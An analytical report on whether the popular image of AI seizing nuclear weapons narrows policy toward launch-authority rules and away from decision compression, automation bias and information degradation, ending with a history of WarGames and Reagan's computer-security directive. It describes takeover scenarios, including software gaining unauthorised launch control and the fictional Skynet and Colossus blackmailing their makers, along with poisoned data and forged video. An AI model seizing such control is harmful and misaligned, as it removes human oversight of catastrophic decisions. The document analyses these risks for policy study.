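# How the image of machines seizing nuclear weapons shapes which AI risks policymakers address

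## The image, the risks, and the claim to be tested

Every nuclear-armed state needs a way to detect an attack and to send its leader's orders to its nuclear forces. The people, sensors, communications and procedures that do this are called nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3. Computers have been part of NC3 for decades. As armed forces adopt more artificial intelligence (AI), governments have to consider how much more machines should be involved in nuclear decisions. Much of the public discussion centers on one image, in which a machine takes control of the weapons and uses them against human wishes.

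This takeover image appears in films such as *The Terminator*, in headlines and in some expert warnings. The obvious response is a launch-authority rule, a law or pledge that only a human may decide to use nuclear weapons. Some critics argue that the image has steered lawmakers and diplomats toward such rules and away from dangers that arise while a human still decides. P. W. Singer (2026), for example, argues in *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* that researchers and policymakers fixate on AI launching nuclear weapons and neglect more realistic threats. Judging that claim requires some knowledge of how a government gets from a sensor reading to a launched missile.

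### From warning to launch

In the United States, only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons. Military planners turn the president's written guidance into strike options long before any crisis, and a military aide keeps those options near the president at all times in a briefcase known as the "football". *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, traces what would happen if sensors detected an attack.

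1. Warning. Infrared satellites detect the heat of a missile's engines almost at once. Ground stations process the data and pass it to the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado, to Strategic Command in Nebraska, which runs the nuclear forces, and to a command centre in the Pentagon.
2. Assessment. Warning crews tell their commanders how confident they are that an attack is under way. Ground radars can add a second reading roughly ten minutes after launch. As the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains, the radars and satellites work on different physical principles, so a fault in one should not show up in the other.
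3. Advice. Officers bring steadily more senior people into an emergency conference, and finally the president. In a massive surprise attack they would probably call the president straight away. The head of Strategic Command sets out the options.
4. Order. The president picks an option, asks for a new one, or waits. Nobody else has to agree. A code on a card known as the "biscuit" proves the president's identity, and the Pentagon command centre can send the encrypted order about a minute later.
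5. Execution. Launch crews check the codes in the order against codes in their safes. Land-based missiles could leave within about two minutes, submarine missiles within about fifteen. Nobody can recall them.

A missile from Russia would take around 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine near the American coast about half that, according to a Congressional Research Service brief on launch authority. Detection, assessment and transmission take up part of this time, so some analysts estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes to absorb the information and decide. Blair (2018), in *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, put it at six minutes or less, in some cases after a briefing of only 30 seconds. Blair added that in exercises and real incidents the conference call often failed to reach key advisers in time, and that sometimes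 none of them joined.

Those figures describe the worst case. A president who considers using nuclear weapons first faces no such deadline. Even under attack, a president can wait, because submarines at sea would probably survive. Some analysts cited by the Congressional Research Service don't consider the option of a prompt launch inherently dangerous, because a president and advisers would be unlikely to interpret an ambiguous signal as an all-out attack. Blair disagreed, arguing that the checklists and expectations around the president create so much pressure to launch before impact that waiting is mostly a theoretical option.

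### Where AI could enter

Automation has gone furthest at the warning step. Rule-based software already identifies missile launches and trajectories and passes them to human operators for validation, according to Mishra and Reiner (2025) in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*. They also describe Pathfinder, a NORAD tool that combines data from more than 300 sensors into one picture. Newer AI could change how such information is processed, checked and shown to commanders. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, connects this prospect with the current rebuilding of American NC3. At the advice step, software could compare courses of action or draft the assessment that a leader hears. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* names early-warning sensors and decision-support tools as the first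 places where AI will play a larger role. AI at the order step, by contrast, would take over the president's part.

Experts differ on how far AI has been integrated into nuclear systems, partly because they define "AI" differently. Mishra and Reiner count older rule-based programs, so by their definition nuclear systems have used AI for decades. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems or its formal decision procedures. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, found nuclear uses "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis and office work, though work continues in areas such as NC3 cybersecurity. Three months later, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*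 warned that integration was under way without adequate safeguards.

Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, worries less about AI in NC3 itself than about AI in the systems around it. Intelligence systems, surveillance sensors and conventional weapons networks all contribute to the information that reaches a leader, and AI is spreading through them quickly. A president could make a nuclear decision based on AI output without knowing that any AI was involved.

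### In, on and out of the loop

Governments usually describe human control with the image of a loop. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* takes its definition from a 2012 Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons. With a human *in* the loop, the system cannot act until a person chooses and authorises the action. With a human *on* the loop, the system can act by itself, but a person supervises and can stop it. With a human *out of* the loop, the system acts without a person authorising the action or supervising it.

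These words came from debates about drones and missiles that pick their own targets, where their meaning is still unsettled. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* cites the Altius drone, which can complete a whole mission alone but whose operators reportedly still approve each attack. The same machine can therefore belong in two categories, depending on how its owner uses it. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, argues that the loop concept suited simple, linear systems but is no longer useful for complex ones. A commentary in War on the Rocks objects that loop language wrongly suggests continuous human oversight.

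For nuclear decisions, a plainer difficulty is that the definition specifies who authorises an action but not what that person knows, how long they have to decide, or who or what prepared the advice. General Anthony Cotton, as head of Strategic Command, promised that AI would "enable and accelerate human decision-making" and that a human would stay in the loop. The two promises are compatible. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, suggests that people reassured by the phrase "in the loop" have in mind someone like Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a computer's attack warning to be false, but an officer who believed the warning would have been just as much in the loop.

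### Risks that remain while a human decides

Three risks of this kind, together called "less visible risks" here, recur in the literature. Decision compression is the shrinking of the time people have to check information and deliberate. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence should raise doubt. Information degradation is the loss of reliability in what decision-makers see, through error, manipulated data or fabricated media.

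Singer traces decision compression mainly to new weapons. Hypersonic glide vehicles manoeuvre around sensors and defences, so they get closer before anyone detects them, and Singer estimates that they cut a decision window of 15 to 30 minutes to less than ten. But 15 to 30 minutes is roughly the whole flight time of an ordinary missile, and by the estimates above, the president already has less than ten of those minutes to decide. Hypersonic weapons would shorten that time further. AI can also have the opposite effect. Mishra and Reiner report that Pathfinder lets operators assess threats faster, which could leave more time for thought, provided that nobody uses the time saved to act sooner.

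Shanahan expects automation bias to be worst in a crisis, when time is short and the evidence is ambiguous. Even if the leader does not have this bias, a watch officer or analyst who trusts a screen too readily can pass up an error that looks to the leader like a human judgement.

Shanahan illustrates information degradation by imagining adversaries who fake a statement by a political or military leader, or tailor disinformation to distort the indicators that analysts watch for signs of attack. *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) adds that AI could corrupt sensor data or orders, and that one side could mistake an AI-enabled cyberattack on NC3 for an attempt to disable its forces.

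### Three scenarios

Three invented cases make the differences easier to hold on to.

In scenario A, a machine orders a launch, either because a government delegated the decision to software or because software gained control that nobody gave it. Only the second case exactly matches the takeover image, but public debate rarely separates the two.

In scenario B, an AI-aided warning system falsely reports an incoming attack with high confidence, and a leader with ten minutes to decide approves retaliation. Every step of the procedure works as designed, with a human in the loop throughout. The scenario fully meets the "always/never" standard that Cortino and Murphy describe for American NC3, which requires that the weapons always respond to a presidential order and never fire without one.

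In scenario C, two nuclear powers are already in a crisis. A fabricated video of a rival commander and poisoned data, which an adversary has altered to mislead, end up in an intelligence summary. The leader may have days to think, but more time helps only if someone uses it to question the summary. The AI that produced the summary may be far removed from anything officials regard as a nuclear system.

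A launch-authority rule forbids the delegated form of scenario A. It would not touch B or C, in which a human gives the order.

### Singer's argument

Singer, a strategist at the think tank New America, published the article in June 2026, a few months after a widely reported King's College London study of language models in simulated nuclear crises. The article begins with four reasons to think no government will hand a launch decision to AI.

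The technology is not good enough for the task. A system would have to resist opponents who feed it false inputs, which has proved very hard. Nobody can train it on past nuclear wars between nuclear-armed opponents either, because there have been none.

Singer cites legal and diplomatic obstacles, including a provision in the American defence act for fiscal year 2025 and the November 2024 agreement between Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping on human control over the use of nuclear weapons. Singer grants that technology may improve and that governments can change or ignore laws, so neither the current limits of technology nor these obstacles are meant to prove the conclusion alone.

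The argument rests mostly on politics. Singer argues that leaders are confident in their own judgement, and would neither hand the gravest decision of their lives to a machine nor follow its advice against their own view. An elected leader who proposed this would face a public of whom only 3% think people should trust information from AI even "almost all of the time". Authoritarian leaders are even less willing to share power. In China, the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also heads the Communist Party, holds the authority to launch.

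Finally, Singer sees no military need for AI in nuclear decisions. Armed forces want AI for fast conventional fighting, where they must find, strike and reassess thousands of moving targets, but nuclear targets are mostly large and chosen in advance. Singer cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. That is suggestive, though a government would be unlikely to publish tenders for its most sensitive nuclear projects.

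Singer thinks arms racing, misperception and machine speed deserve policymakers' attention. AI intensifies arms races because leaders believe the winner may take everything and a state that falls behind may never catch up. Singer contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, which China has maintained with about 16% as many warheads as the United States. Misperception covers deliberate deception, faulty AI output and overconfidence about new weapons, whose strength nobody can measure by counting them, as they once did with battleships. Machine speed refers to weapons that shorten warning time, especially hypersonic ones. Singer would prioritize regulating these weapons over what the article calls "purely symbolic measures" to keep AI away from nuclear weapons.

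The list only partly overlaps with the less visible risks, and automation bias is nearly absent from it. Machine speed corresponds to decision compression, and misperception covers much of information degradation, but arms racing is a cause of insecurity between states rather than a fault in decision-making.

### Objections, and a disagreement among the critics

A reader commenting beneath Singer's article accepts its general message but raises two objections. One is that leaders will consult AI. The reader doubts that a president would decline to ask a system that knew more than any human adviser and answered instantly, even if it were only one voice among many. Singer's appeal to self-confidence is weaker here, because a confident leader can ask for advice without feeling that they are giving up power, and presidents already rely on options and assessments that other people prepared.

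The other objection is that the Soviet Perimeter system already partly automated retaliation, although *Bad Idea*, a commentary from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, describes Perimeter as passing launch authority to junior officers rather than firing by itself. The commentary was a reply to a 2019 article that urged the United States to build its own automated "dead hand" because hypersonic weapons and nuclear cruise missiles would leave American leaders too little time. This complicates Singer's division between fanciful and realistic risks, because decision compression, one of the realistic risks, has already been used to argue for bringing about scenario A. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) raises another possible motive, that AI could make nuclear threats more effective.

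Singer's four reasons also concern only what governments would choose, not whether software could gain control without permission. Knight-Boyle notes that the older American systems were largely safe from cyberattack because they had no connection to the internet, and that modernisation will make them more exposed. This exposure does not make a machine takeover likely, but it does mean that leaders' reluctance cannot rule one out.

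Critics of the takeover image disagree about automation bias. Singer doubts that leaders would follow AI advice against their own judgement. The Federation of American Scientists puts automation bias first in its list of hazards, and Shanahan treats it as something that makes every other error worse. Both sides could be right about different people. Scenario B could occur even if Singer is right, because it requires only that the president, with a few minutes and no independent source, has no conviction to set against the warning, or that the officers lower down had none. Critics who say that the image hides the real danger therefore do not all mean the same danger, and evidence that policy neglects one of these risks does not show that it neglects the others.

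### The claim in four parts

The charge against the takeover image combines four claims, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| The image is prominent | Frequent use in hearings, speeches and news, compared with mentions of other risks | Officials seldom use it, or use it only in passing |
| Policy concentrates on launch authority | Laws and pledges that deal mainly with who may order a launch | Provisions on warning, decision time or the quality of information |
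| The image caused this concentration | Records that link the image to particular decisions; experiments in which exposure changes policy preferences | Other causes that explain the same rules equally well |
| Other risks lost attention as a result | Less attention or money for them than they would otherwise have had | Attention to them that held steady or grew alongside interest in launch rules |

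The second claim depends partly on what counts as policy. The *Defense Primer* sums up congressional interest in AI and NC3 as concern that autonomous systems might authorise a launch, which fits the critics' account. But Congress has also addressed decision time, in a provision that a survey of AI provisions alone would miss. The defence act for fiscal year 2019 called for a study of ways to give the president longer to decide, which led Chambers, Warden and colleagues to write *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*.

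It is harder to show that the image shaped policy, and Singer's own article offers another explanation. Singer writes that Biden and Xi agreed so easily because neither would ever have considered letting AI decide whether to use nuclear weapons. If so, the pledge required little of them, and leaders might have made it even without films about rogue computers. Shanahan similarly observes that automated launch is relatively easy to prohibit, while the subtler risks are not.

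The last claim is that attention to one risk displaces attention to others, or action on them. Singer names ten funders of research on AI and nuclear war but does not say how much they or anyone else spends on the risks the article calls neglected, so the list shows interest in one subject but not that the others lost support. Shanahan writes that the consensus on human control overshadows the harder problem of AI elsewhere in the system, but also welcomes that consensus as a beginning. Launch rules could crowd out work on the less visible risks, or they could draw officials into discussions that later cover those risks. Distinguishing between these effects requires evidence from before and after the rules appeared, or an experiment that varies what people see and then measures their concern about the other risks.

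## Theories of how an image could steer policy, and rival explanations

For the takeover image to shape a law, legislators or diplomats have to notice the danger, treat it as a problem for government, choose a remedy and write it into a text. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) separates the question of why some issues reach the agenda from the question of why some options become policy. The image might explain only why Congress discusses AI and nuclear weapons at all, and something else might explain why the discussion ends in a launch-authority rule.

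### Ease of imagining

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. In one of their experiments, 68 people heard recorded word pairs and then judged whether each pair had occurred two or three times. They rated related pairs such as "knife" and "fork" as more frequent than unrelated ones, although both kinds occurred equally often.

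Tversky and Kahneman proposed that when an event is unique, and so has no past cases to count, people build scenarios and take a plausible one as a sign that the event is likely. They expected people to consider only simple scenarios, in which few things change at once, and thought that one compelling scenario might keep others from coming to mind. A machine that orders a launch (scenario A) is a simple story. Scenario C needs a crisis, a forged video, altered data and an intelligence summary, so a legislator would think of it less readily and rate it as less likely. That legislator would put machine launch at the top of the agenda and draft a rule against a machine giving the order.

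Tversky and Kahneman suggested that many people must have noticed that accidental nuclear war seems more probable after a movie that portrays one. They were appealing to common experience and did not test the claim. Vividness also favours stories other than machine takeover. The story of Petrov and the false alarm of 1983 is easy to remember too, and it is much closer to scenario B.

### Competing pictures, separate institutions

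In *The Politics of Disequilibrium*, the proposal for a book on American policymaking, Baumgartner and Jones (1991) focused more on institutions than on individual minds. They defined a policy image as the way people understand and discuss a policy, and a venue as an institution with authority over it. For example, Americans in 1955 expected nuclear power to make electricity too cheap to meter, but two decades later they considered it dangerous. Baumgartner and Jones followed this issue and seven others through decades of press coverage and congressional records. They argued that every policy has rival images but that public attention tends to settle on one at a time, and that policy often changes when the dominant image does.

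In the case of AI and nuclear weapons, the image would influence legislation through committees. If the image of a machine takeover dominates public discussion, elected members will treat the subject as a question of who controls the weapons, and a bill based on that question will specify who may order a launch. People who see the subject as a matter of sensor reliability or software testing will tend to leave it to specialists. Different venues can favour different images at the same time, so work on automation bias may continue steadily elsewhere even if public hearings don't mention it.

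This method can show an image and a policy changing together over time, but not that the image changed the policy, because a change in policy can also alter the coverage. Baumgartner and Jones discuss issues such as child abuse, where the activity has no legitimate defenders and nobody can offer a competing image. The launch of nuclear weapons by a machine is nearly such an issue. Policies on these issues can still range from education and treatment to criminal law, so broad agreement that a machine should never launch nuclear weapons does not determine what officials will do about it.

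### Windows and focusing events

The political scientist John Kingdon described policymaking as three streams. The problem stream holds the troubles that compete for officials' attention, and the policy stream holds the solutions that specialists have ready. The politics stream consists of the party balance, interest groups and the national mood as officials perceive it. When advocates manage to join the three, a window opens briefly and a proposal can get through. Problems often need a push first. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) recounts Kingdon's list of possible pushes, which included a crisis, a policymaker's personal experience and "a powerful symbol that catches on".

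The takeover image could be such a symbol. A senator might watch a film or read an alarming headline when an adviser has a one-line rule ready, and if nobody powerful objects, the rule goes into the next defence bill. Framing also matters, because the way people define a problem narrows the solutions they consider. If they define it as a machine making the decision, they will look for ways to have a human make it instead. But according to a course summary on MIT OpenCourseWare, Kingdon found that symbols and personal experience mostly reinforced existing concerns, which is a reason not to give symbols too much credit.

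*After Disaster*, Birkland's study of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, defines a focusing event more strictly than Kingdon does. A potential focusing event is sudden and fairly rare. It harms an identifiable place or community, or reveals possible harm to one, and policymakers and the public learn of it at almost the same time. A film hardly fits this definition. The false alarm of 1983 revealed a possible catastrophe, but the public learned of it only years later. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 was sudden and public, but it did no harm comparable to that of an oil spill. If launch bills followed that release, general interest in AI might explain them better than any picture of rogue machines.

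Attention to a problem doesn't guarantee a law, let alone a useful one. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill broke a long deadlock and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, but school shootings seldom change policy despite drawing much attention. DeLeo and colleagues write that single events rarely create an opportunity for policy change by themselves, and that many new laws do little more than reinforce the status quo.

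### Laws that reassure

Murray Edelman, another political scientist, studied what a law does for people who never check its effects. Edelman (1960), in *Symbols and Political Quiescence*, distinguished wanting resources from wanting symbols that a threat is under control. A company knows whether its subsidy has arrived, but a worried citizen often can't tell whether a law provides any protection. Edelman (1973), in *The State as a Provider of Symbolic Outputs*, argued that people are most eager for reassurance when anxiety is widespread and the problem is ambiguous. One example was the American commissions that regulate electricity and gas prices. Economists had concluded that the commissions typically did little to keep prices low, but consumers accepted increases that they would have resented from an unregulated company.

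AI in nuclear systems is an ambiguous subject that causes much anxiety. In Edelman's terms, the takeover image would be a condensation symbol, which gathers many fears into one act or event, so that people respond to the fears rather than to facts they could verify. On this account, officials see the anxiety and forbid the feared act. The wording of the ban may itself reassure the public, since Edelman (1974), in *Language and Social Problems*, thought that a statute's definitions and commands do so whatever their content. People then stop pressing for action, and the remaining dangers receive less scrutiny. The people spreading the image need not be cynical, because Edelman held that those who spread the most powerful symbols believe in them.

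Edelman went further in his 1964 book, writing that the provisions of a law with the least effect on who gets what receive the most publicity (quoted in Econlib's *A Must Read*, 2010). A reader commenting on that essay asked why banks would fight a new financial regulator if it were merely a symbol. Similarly, if the Pentagon or its contractors resisted a launch rule, that would suggest the rule constrains someone. Edelman's theory also fits launch rules imperfectly. In his cases an organised group profited while the public relaxed, but it is not obvious who profits from launch rules, except perhaps the developers of warning and decision-support software.

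### Imagined futures

*Containing the Atom* (Jasanoff and Kim, 2009) compared how the United States and South Korea imagined nuclear power. The US government presented itself as the responsible regulator of a technology that might run out of control, while in South Korea nuclear power stood for national development. Jasanoff and Kim argued that this difference underlay the countries' very different responses to the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. They called such national visions sociotechnical imaginaries. In *Sociotechnical Imaginaries and Science and Technology Policy*, Jasanoff, Kim and Sperling defined these as imagined forms of social life and order built around a scientific or technological project, and held that they can influence technical design and public spending.

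On this theory, American officials already see their government as responsible for containing dangerous technology, so they would see AI near nuclear weapons as one more thing to contain. A law that keeps a person in charge would restate the role they believe the state has always had. Fiction can contribute to such a vision. The Harvard Program on Science, Technology and Society cites *Frankenstein*, which became an emblem of technology out of control, and *Godzilla*, which helped define how people imagined nuclear catastrophe after the Second World War.

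A later definition of sociotechnical imaginaries, quoted in the British Society for Literature and Science's review of *Dreamscapes of Modernity* (2017), limits them to visions of desirable futures, so machine takeover, a feared future, doesn't fit. Its desirable counterpart, a state that always keeps its weapons under human control, fits better. A vision that lasts for decades also can't easily explain why a bill passed in a particular year.

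### Explanations that do not need the image

Singer argues that Biden and Xi reached their agreement easily because it required little of either country. The same reason could explain why states adopt launch-authority rules in general. Reducing decision compression, by contrast, might require a state to give up a weapon or change its alert procedures, and the people responsible for these would object.

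A launch rule also fits in one sentence, so diplomats can easily translate it and legislators can explain it to voters. Automation bias is harder to legislate against, because telling operators to trust software exactly as much as it deserves is useless without test data, training and some standard for acceptable error. But some remedies for the less visible risks are just as short. For example, "No officer may recommend a launch until two independent types of sensor have confirmed the attack" addresses false warning. If policymakers favor launch rules because they are short, they should favor rules like this too.

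Secrecy and technical difficulty could also have pushed the less visible risks out of public debate, without any influence from films. Governments don't publish the error rates of warning software or the detailed procedures of the crews who use it. Members of Congress may hear about these in closed sessions, and engineers may deal with them as ordinary safety work. Edelman observed that persuading the public that an issue is professional rather than political weakens criticism of it. If this explanation is right, the public record would understate the work on these risks.

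The wording of the rules, such as the phrase "in the loop", may also come from the debate about autonomous conventional weapons, which diplomats had held for about a decade before the Biden–Xi agreement. An official drafting a nuclear text would find familiar phrases there that lawyers had already approved. That debate centered on whether a person or a machine chooses the target, so anyone who borrowed its language would also borrow its emphasis on who decides.

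Then there is the possibility that the rule is simply prudent. Suppose that it lowers the yearly chance of a machine-ordered nuclear war by Δp, that such a war would do harm H, and that the rule costs C, all in comparable units. The rule is worth having if

Δp × H > C.

If the rule cuts the yearly chance of such a war by one in ten million and the war would kill 100 million people (both figures are invented), the pledge would save an expected ten lives a year and require giving up almost nothing. The danger also has some basis in fact. CSIS describes an American research project of the late 1980s, the Survivable Adaptive Planning Experiment, which explored using AI to turn intelligence into nuclear targeting plans for crewed bombers. It had no authority to launch. The 2019 proposal for an American "dead hand" went further, and senior military leaders took it seriously enough to express scepticism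 publicly.

Scenarios B and C, however, could end in a war just as terrible, and a good safeguard against them might reduce the probability of war by more than a launch rule would. Prudence can explain why a government adopts a launch rule, but a prudent government would also adopt the other safeguards unless they cost much more or work less well.

Several of these explanations could be true at once, and the image could also have had an influence. A film might prompt a senator to raise the subject, an older text might supply the wording, and the light burden of a launch rule might explain why nobody voted against it. Proof that launch rules impose little burden would therefore not show that the image had no influence.

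### Whether one worry displaces another

Fiction could inspire a law without leading policymakers to neglect other risks, so anyone who claims that it does both has to explain why attention to one danger would reduce attention to the rest. The best-known candidate explanation is the finite pool of worry, the hypothesis that people have a limited capacity for concern, so that more worry about one danger leaves less for others. Weber (2006), in *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk*, drew on evidence that worry drives decisions about risk, and that people who feel no alarm take no precautions. *Risk as Feelings* (Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues, 2001) had earlier emphasised the role of emotion, against theories in which people mainly calculate consequences. Weber suggested simulating the concrete consequences of climate change to make people feel the danger,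 but advised caution because concern about other risks might fall.

If this holds for legislators, one who is frightened of rogue machines will have less concern left for a watch officer who trusts a screen too readily. Committees can also hold only so many hearings, and DeLeo and colleagues note that advocates in heated debates sometimes flood the discussion with their own version of a problem to crowd out others. Edelman's theory implies that concern fades later, once the law has passed and people feel safe. Psychologists describe a similar pattern in individuals, called single-action bias, in which a person takes one step against a danger and then stops.

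Alarm about one danger may also make people more worried about others. Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky found in 1983 that people who read a distressing news report about one death gave higher estimates of the frequency of many other dangers, including unrelated ones. Legislators who acquire staff and expertise because of the takeover image could also use both for later questions about warning software.

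Simple counts can't show whether attention to launch authority displaces attention to less visible risks. Displacement means that the less visible risks would have been mentioned more if launch authority had been mentioned less. Suppose that yearly mentions of launch authority in hearings rise from 10 to 90, and mentions of the less visible risks rise from 10 to 30. Mentions of the less visible risks have tripled, but their share has fallen from 50% to 25%. A general surge of interest in AI could produce both increases without either affecting the other.

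### Predictions that could fail

Some of these predictions overlap, so the most useful findings are those that fit one explanation and contradict another.

| Explanation | What to expect if it is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | People who have just met a takeover story rate machine launch as more likely and support launch rules more strongly | Exposure changes neither |
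| Policy images and venues | The takeover image dominates public venues before launch rules appear, while specialist venues discuss other risks | The rules come first, or every venue discusses the subject in the same way |
| Windows and focusing events | Bills cluster after a prominent film, headline or incident, and sponsors refer to it | Bills appear at a steady rate, or sponsors cite other reasons |
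| Symbolic reassurance | Rules receive wide publicity, meet little resistance and change no programme; public pressure falls after they pass | Agencies resist the rules or change programmes to comply; pressure continues |
| Sociotechnical imaginaries | Countries with different traditions of nuclear policy frame their rules differently | Countries with very different traditions use nearly the same terms |
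| Low cost | Cheap pledges appear even where the image is absent, and costly ones stall even where it is strong | States accept launch rules that require real sacrifices |
| One-sentence rules | Equally short rules on warning or decision time also succeed | Short rules on those subjects fail, or nobody proposes them |
| Technical and secret risks | Closed or specialist settings give the less visible risks much more attention than public ones do | Budgets, declassified records and specialist reports neglect them too |
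| Inherited wording | Nuclear texts repeat phrases from earlier texts on autonomous weapons | The phrases are new, or appeared in nuclear documents first |
| Prudence | Officials call machine launch unlikely, justify the rule by the scale of the harm, and also act on other grave risks | Officials ignore equally grave risks that they could reduce as cheaply |
| Finite pool of worry | Greater alarm about takeover lowers concern about the less visible risks | Concern about them holds steady or rises |
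| Spreading alarm | Greater alarm about takeover raises concern about the less visible risks | Concern about them holds steady or falls |

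## Historical cases: when films and false alarms reached policymakers

Officials have sometimes watched a film about computers or nuclear war shortly before changing a policy. To show that the film made a difference, historians have to establish who saw it, what that person then asked others to do, and what the government would have done anyway. They can settle the first two points from screening lists and minutes. The third always takes some judgement, because they can't observe what would have happened in 1983 without *WarGames*. An aide's recollection that a film alarmed the president is some evidence of influence, but proof would require more, such as plans that changed direction after the viewing in a way that matched the film.

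The surviving stories are also a biased sample, because people retell the one about the president who saw a movie and acted, but not cases where a president saw a movie and did nothing. The false alarms at NORAD in 1979 and 1980 are a useful comparison because officials acted without a film prompting them.

### From the doomsday machine to Skynet

In *'Skynet' Revisited*, Klare (2020) picks out three films in which machines launch nuclear weapons. In *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), the Soviet Union has built a doomsday machine that will detonate automatically if American nuclear forces attack. A rogue American general orders an attack, nobody manages to stop it, and the machine detonates as designed. In *WarGames* (1983), a teenager breaks into a military supercomputer called WOPR, which believes it is playing a game and tries to fight a real nuclear war. In *The Terminator* (1984), a superintelligent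 computer called Skynet controls American nuclear weapons and uses them to eliminate humanity. In another film, *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), an American defence computer joins forces with its Soviet counterpart and uses the missiles to blackmail its makers.

The doomsday machine is the delegated form of scenario A, since a government chose to automate its retaliation. Colossus and Skynet are full versions of the takeover image, but even Skynet needed some help from the government. In *Terminator 2* (1991), the authorities put the computer in charge and removed human decisions from strategic defence. A launch-authority rule would forbid that step, so a legislator who took the plot seriously could move fairly directly from the film to the rule.

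Some writers invoke these films to raise other worries. Klare pointed out that no Pentagon plan resembled WOPR or Skynet, but worried that humans would keep the final decision while machines assessed the enemy's intentions and narrowed down the responses. Klare warned that a stressed president might trust the computer over their own judgement, that skilled adversaries could fool it, and that automated systems on opposing sides could set each other off in a "flash war", much as trading algorithms can crash a stock market. The article called for closer oversight by Congress and talks with Russia and China, as well as human control.

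The *Scientific American* opinion essay *Has AI Already Brought Us the Terminator Future?* comes closer to what critics of the takeover image describe. It begins with the opening scene of *The Terminator* and ends with a call for laws to keep humans in nuclear decisions. It also quotes a proposal by former senator Sam Nunn and others to give leaders more time to decide, and includes an interview with Edouard Harris, co-founder of Gladstone AI, who suggested that states might hand their arsenals to AI for fear of being duped by AI disinformation. The writer knew about the risks of compressed decision time and degraded information but still asked for a launch rule. However, this is a single magazine essay, not a policy, and Klare's article shows that the same films can lead a writer to the less visible risks.

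### Reagan watches *WarGames*

President Ronald Reagan saw *WarGames* at Camp David on 4 June 1983, the weekend of its release. The War Zone's *War Games the film that inspired Reagan to take cybersecurity seriously* takes the date from the Reagan Library's list of films the president watched. At a White House meeting a few days later, Reagan asked whether anyone else had seen it. Nobody had, so he described the plot at length. According to MEL Magazine, the defence experts in the room tried not to smirk as he spoke.

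According to Kaplan (2016), Reagan asked General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether a break-in like the one in the film was possible. Vessey reported a week later that the problem was "much worse than you think". Reagan's question led to memos and studies across several agencies. On 17 September 1984, fifteen months after asking it, Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 145 (NSDD-145), a classified directive on the security of government telecommunications and computers.

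The film depicts two dangers. It opens with a drill in which many missile officers fail to turn their launch keys, after which the military replaces them with a computer. A viewer could reasonably have wanted a law to put the officers back. Reagan asked about the other danger, that an outsider could break into the military's most sensitive computers, and the studies that followed examined that danger. NSDD-145 set up a cabinet-level group, put the secretary of defense in charge, and directed the group to look for ways to protect private as well as government data. One concern was that pieces of unclassified information could reveal secrets when combined. The directive did not restrict who or what could order a launch.

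The best-known case in which a film about a nuclear-armed computer reached a president led to work on computer security, which is closer to information degradation than to scenario A. This fits poorly with the claim that the takeover image steers policy toward launch authority. However, the work overlaps only partly with information degradation, because the directive dealt largely with keeping information secret, which does not ensure that warning messages are accurate.

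It is harder to say how much the film contributed to the directive. New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* calls the episode one of the best examples of science fiction directly influencing policy. But New America, The War Zone and the legal website FindLaw all rely on Kaplan, so their agreement adds little evidence. Kaplan's account is still strong on the screening and the question that followed, because the screening has a date and the question was about the film and went to an officer who could order an inquiry.

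Some such policy would probably have come anyway. FindLaw notes that a small group of scientists had worried about computer security since the first days of the ARPAnet, the forerunner of the internet, and that American intelligence was already exploiting similar holes in Russian and Chinese systems. In 1977, President Jimmy Carter had signed a directive on protecting telecommunications, which NSDD-145 replaced. Even the film's premise came partly from an expert. The screenwriters had asked Willis Ware, a RAND Corporation computer scientist who had published a warning about shared computers in 1967, whether a teenager could really get in. Ware's concern thus reached the president through a film, after specialists had discussed it among themselves for some 16 years. The film most likely affected when and how urgently the White House acted, while the specialists supplied most of the policy's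 substance. In Kingdon's terms, the film helped open a policy window for solutions that already existed.

### The film goes to Congress

Legislators also watched clips from *WarGames* at hearings on computer security, according to BGR's *Ronald Reagan's Landmark Cybersecurity Policies Were Influenced By A Classic '80s Techno-Thriller*. The best-known hearing took place before a House science subcommittee in September 1983. The following year, a House committee reporting on a computer-crime bill said the film realistically showed how a personal computer could dial into other machines. Congress made some forms of computer intrusion a federal crime in October 1984 and passed the broader Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in 1986.

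BGR presents the 1986 act as an outgrowth of NSDD-145, but the directive covered how agencies should protect their own systems, while the act defined which intrusions were crimes. The first computer-crime law also came only a month after the directive, too soon to have resulted from it.

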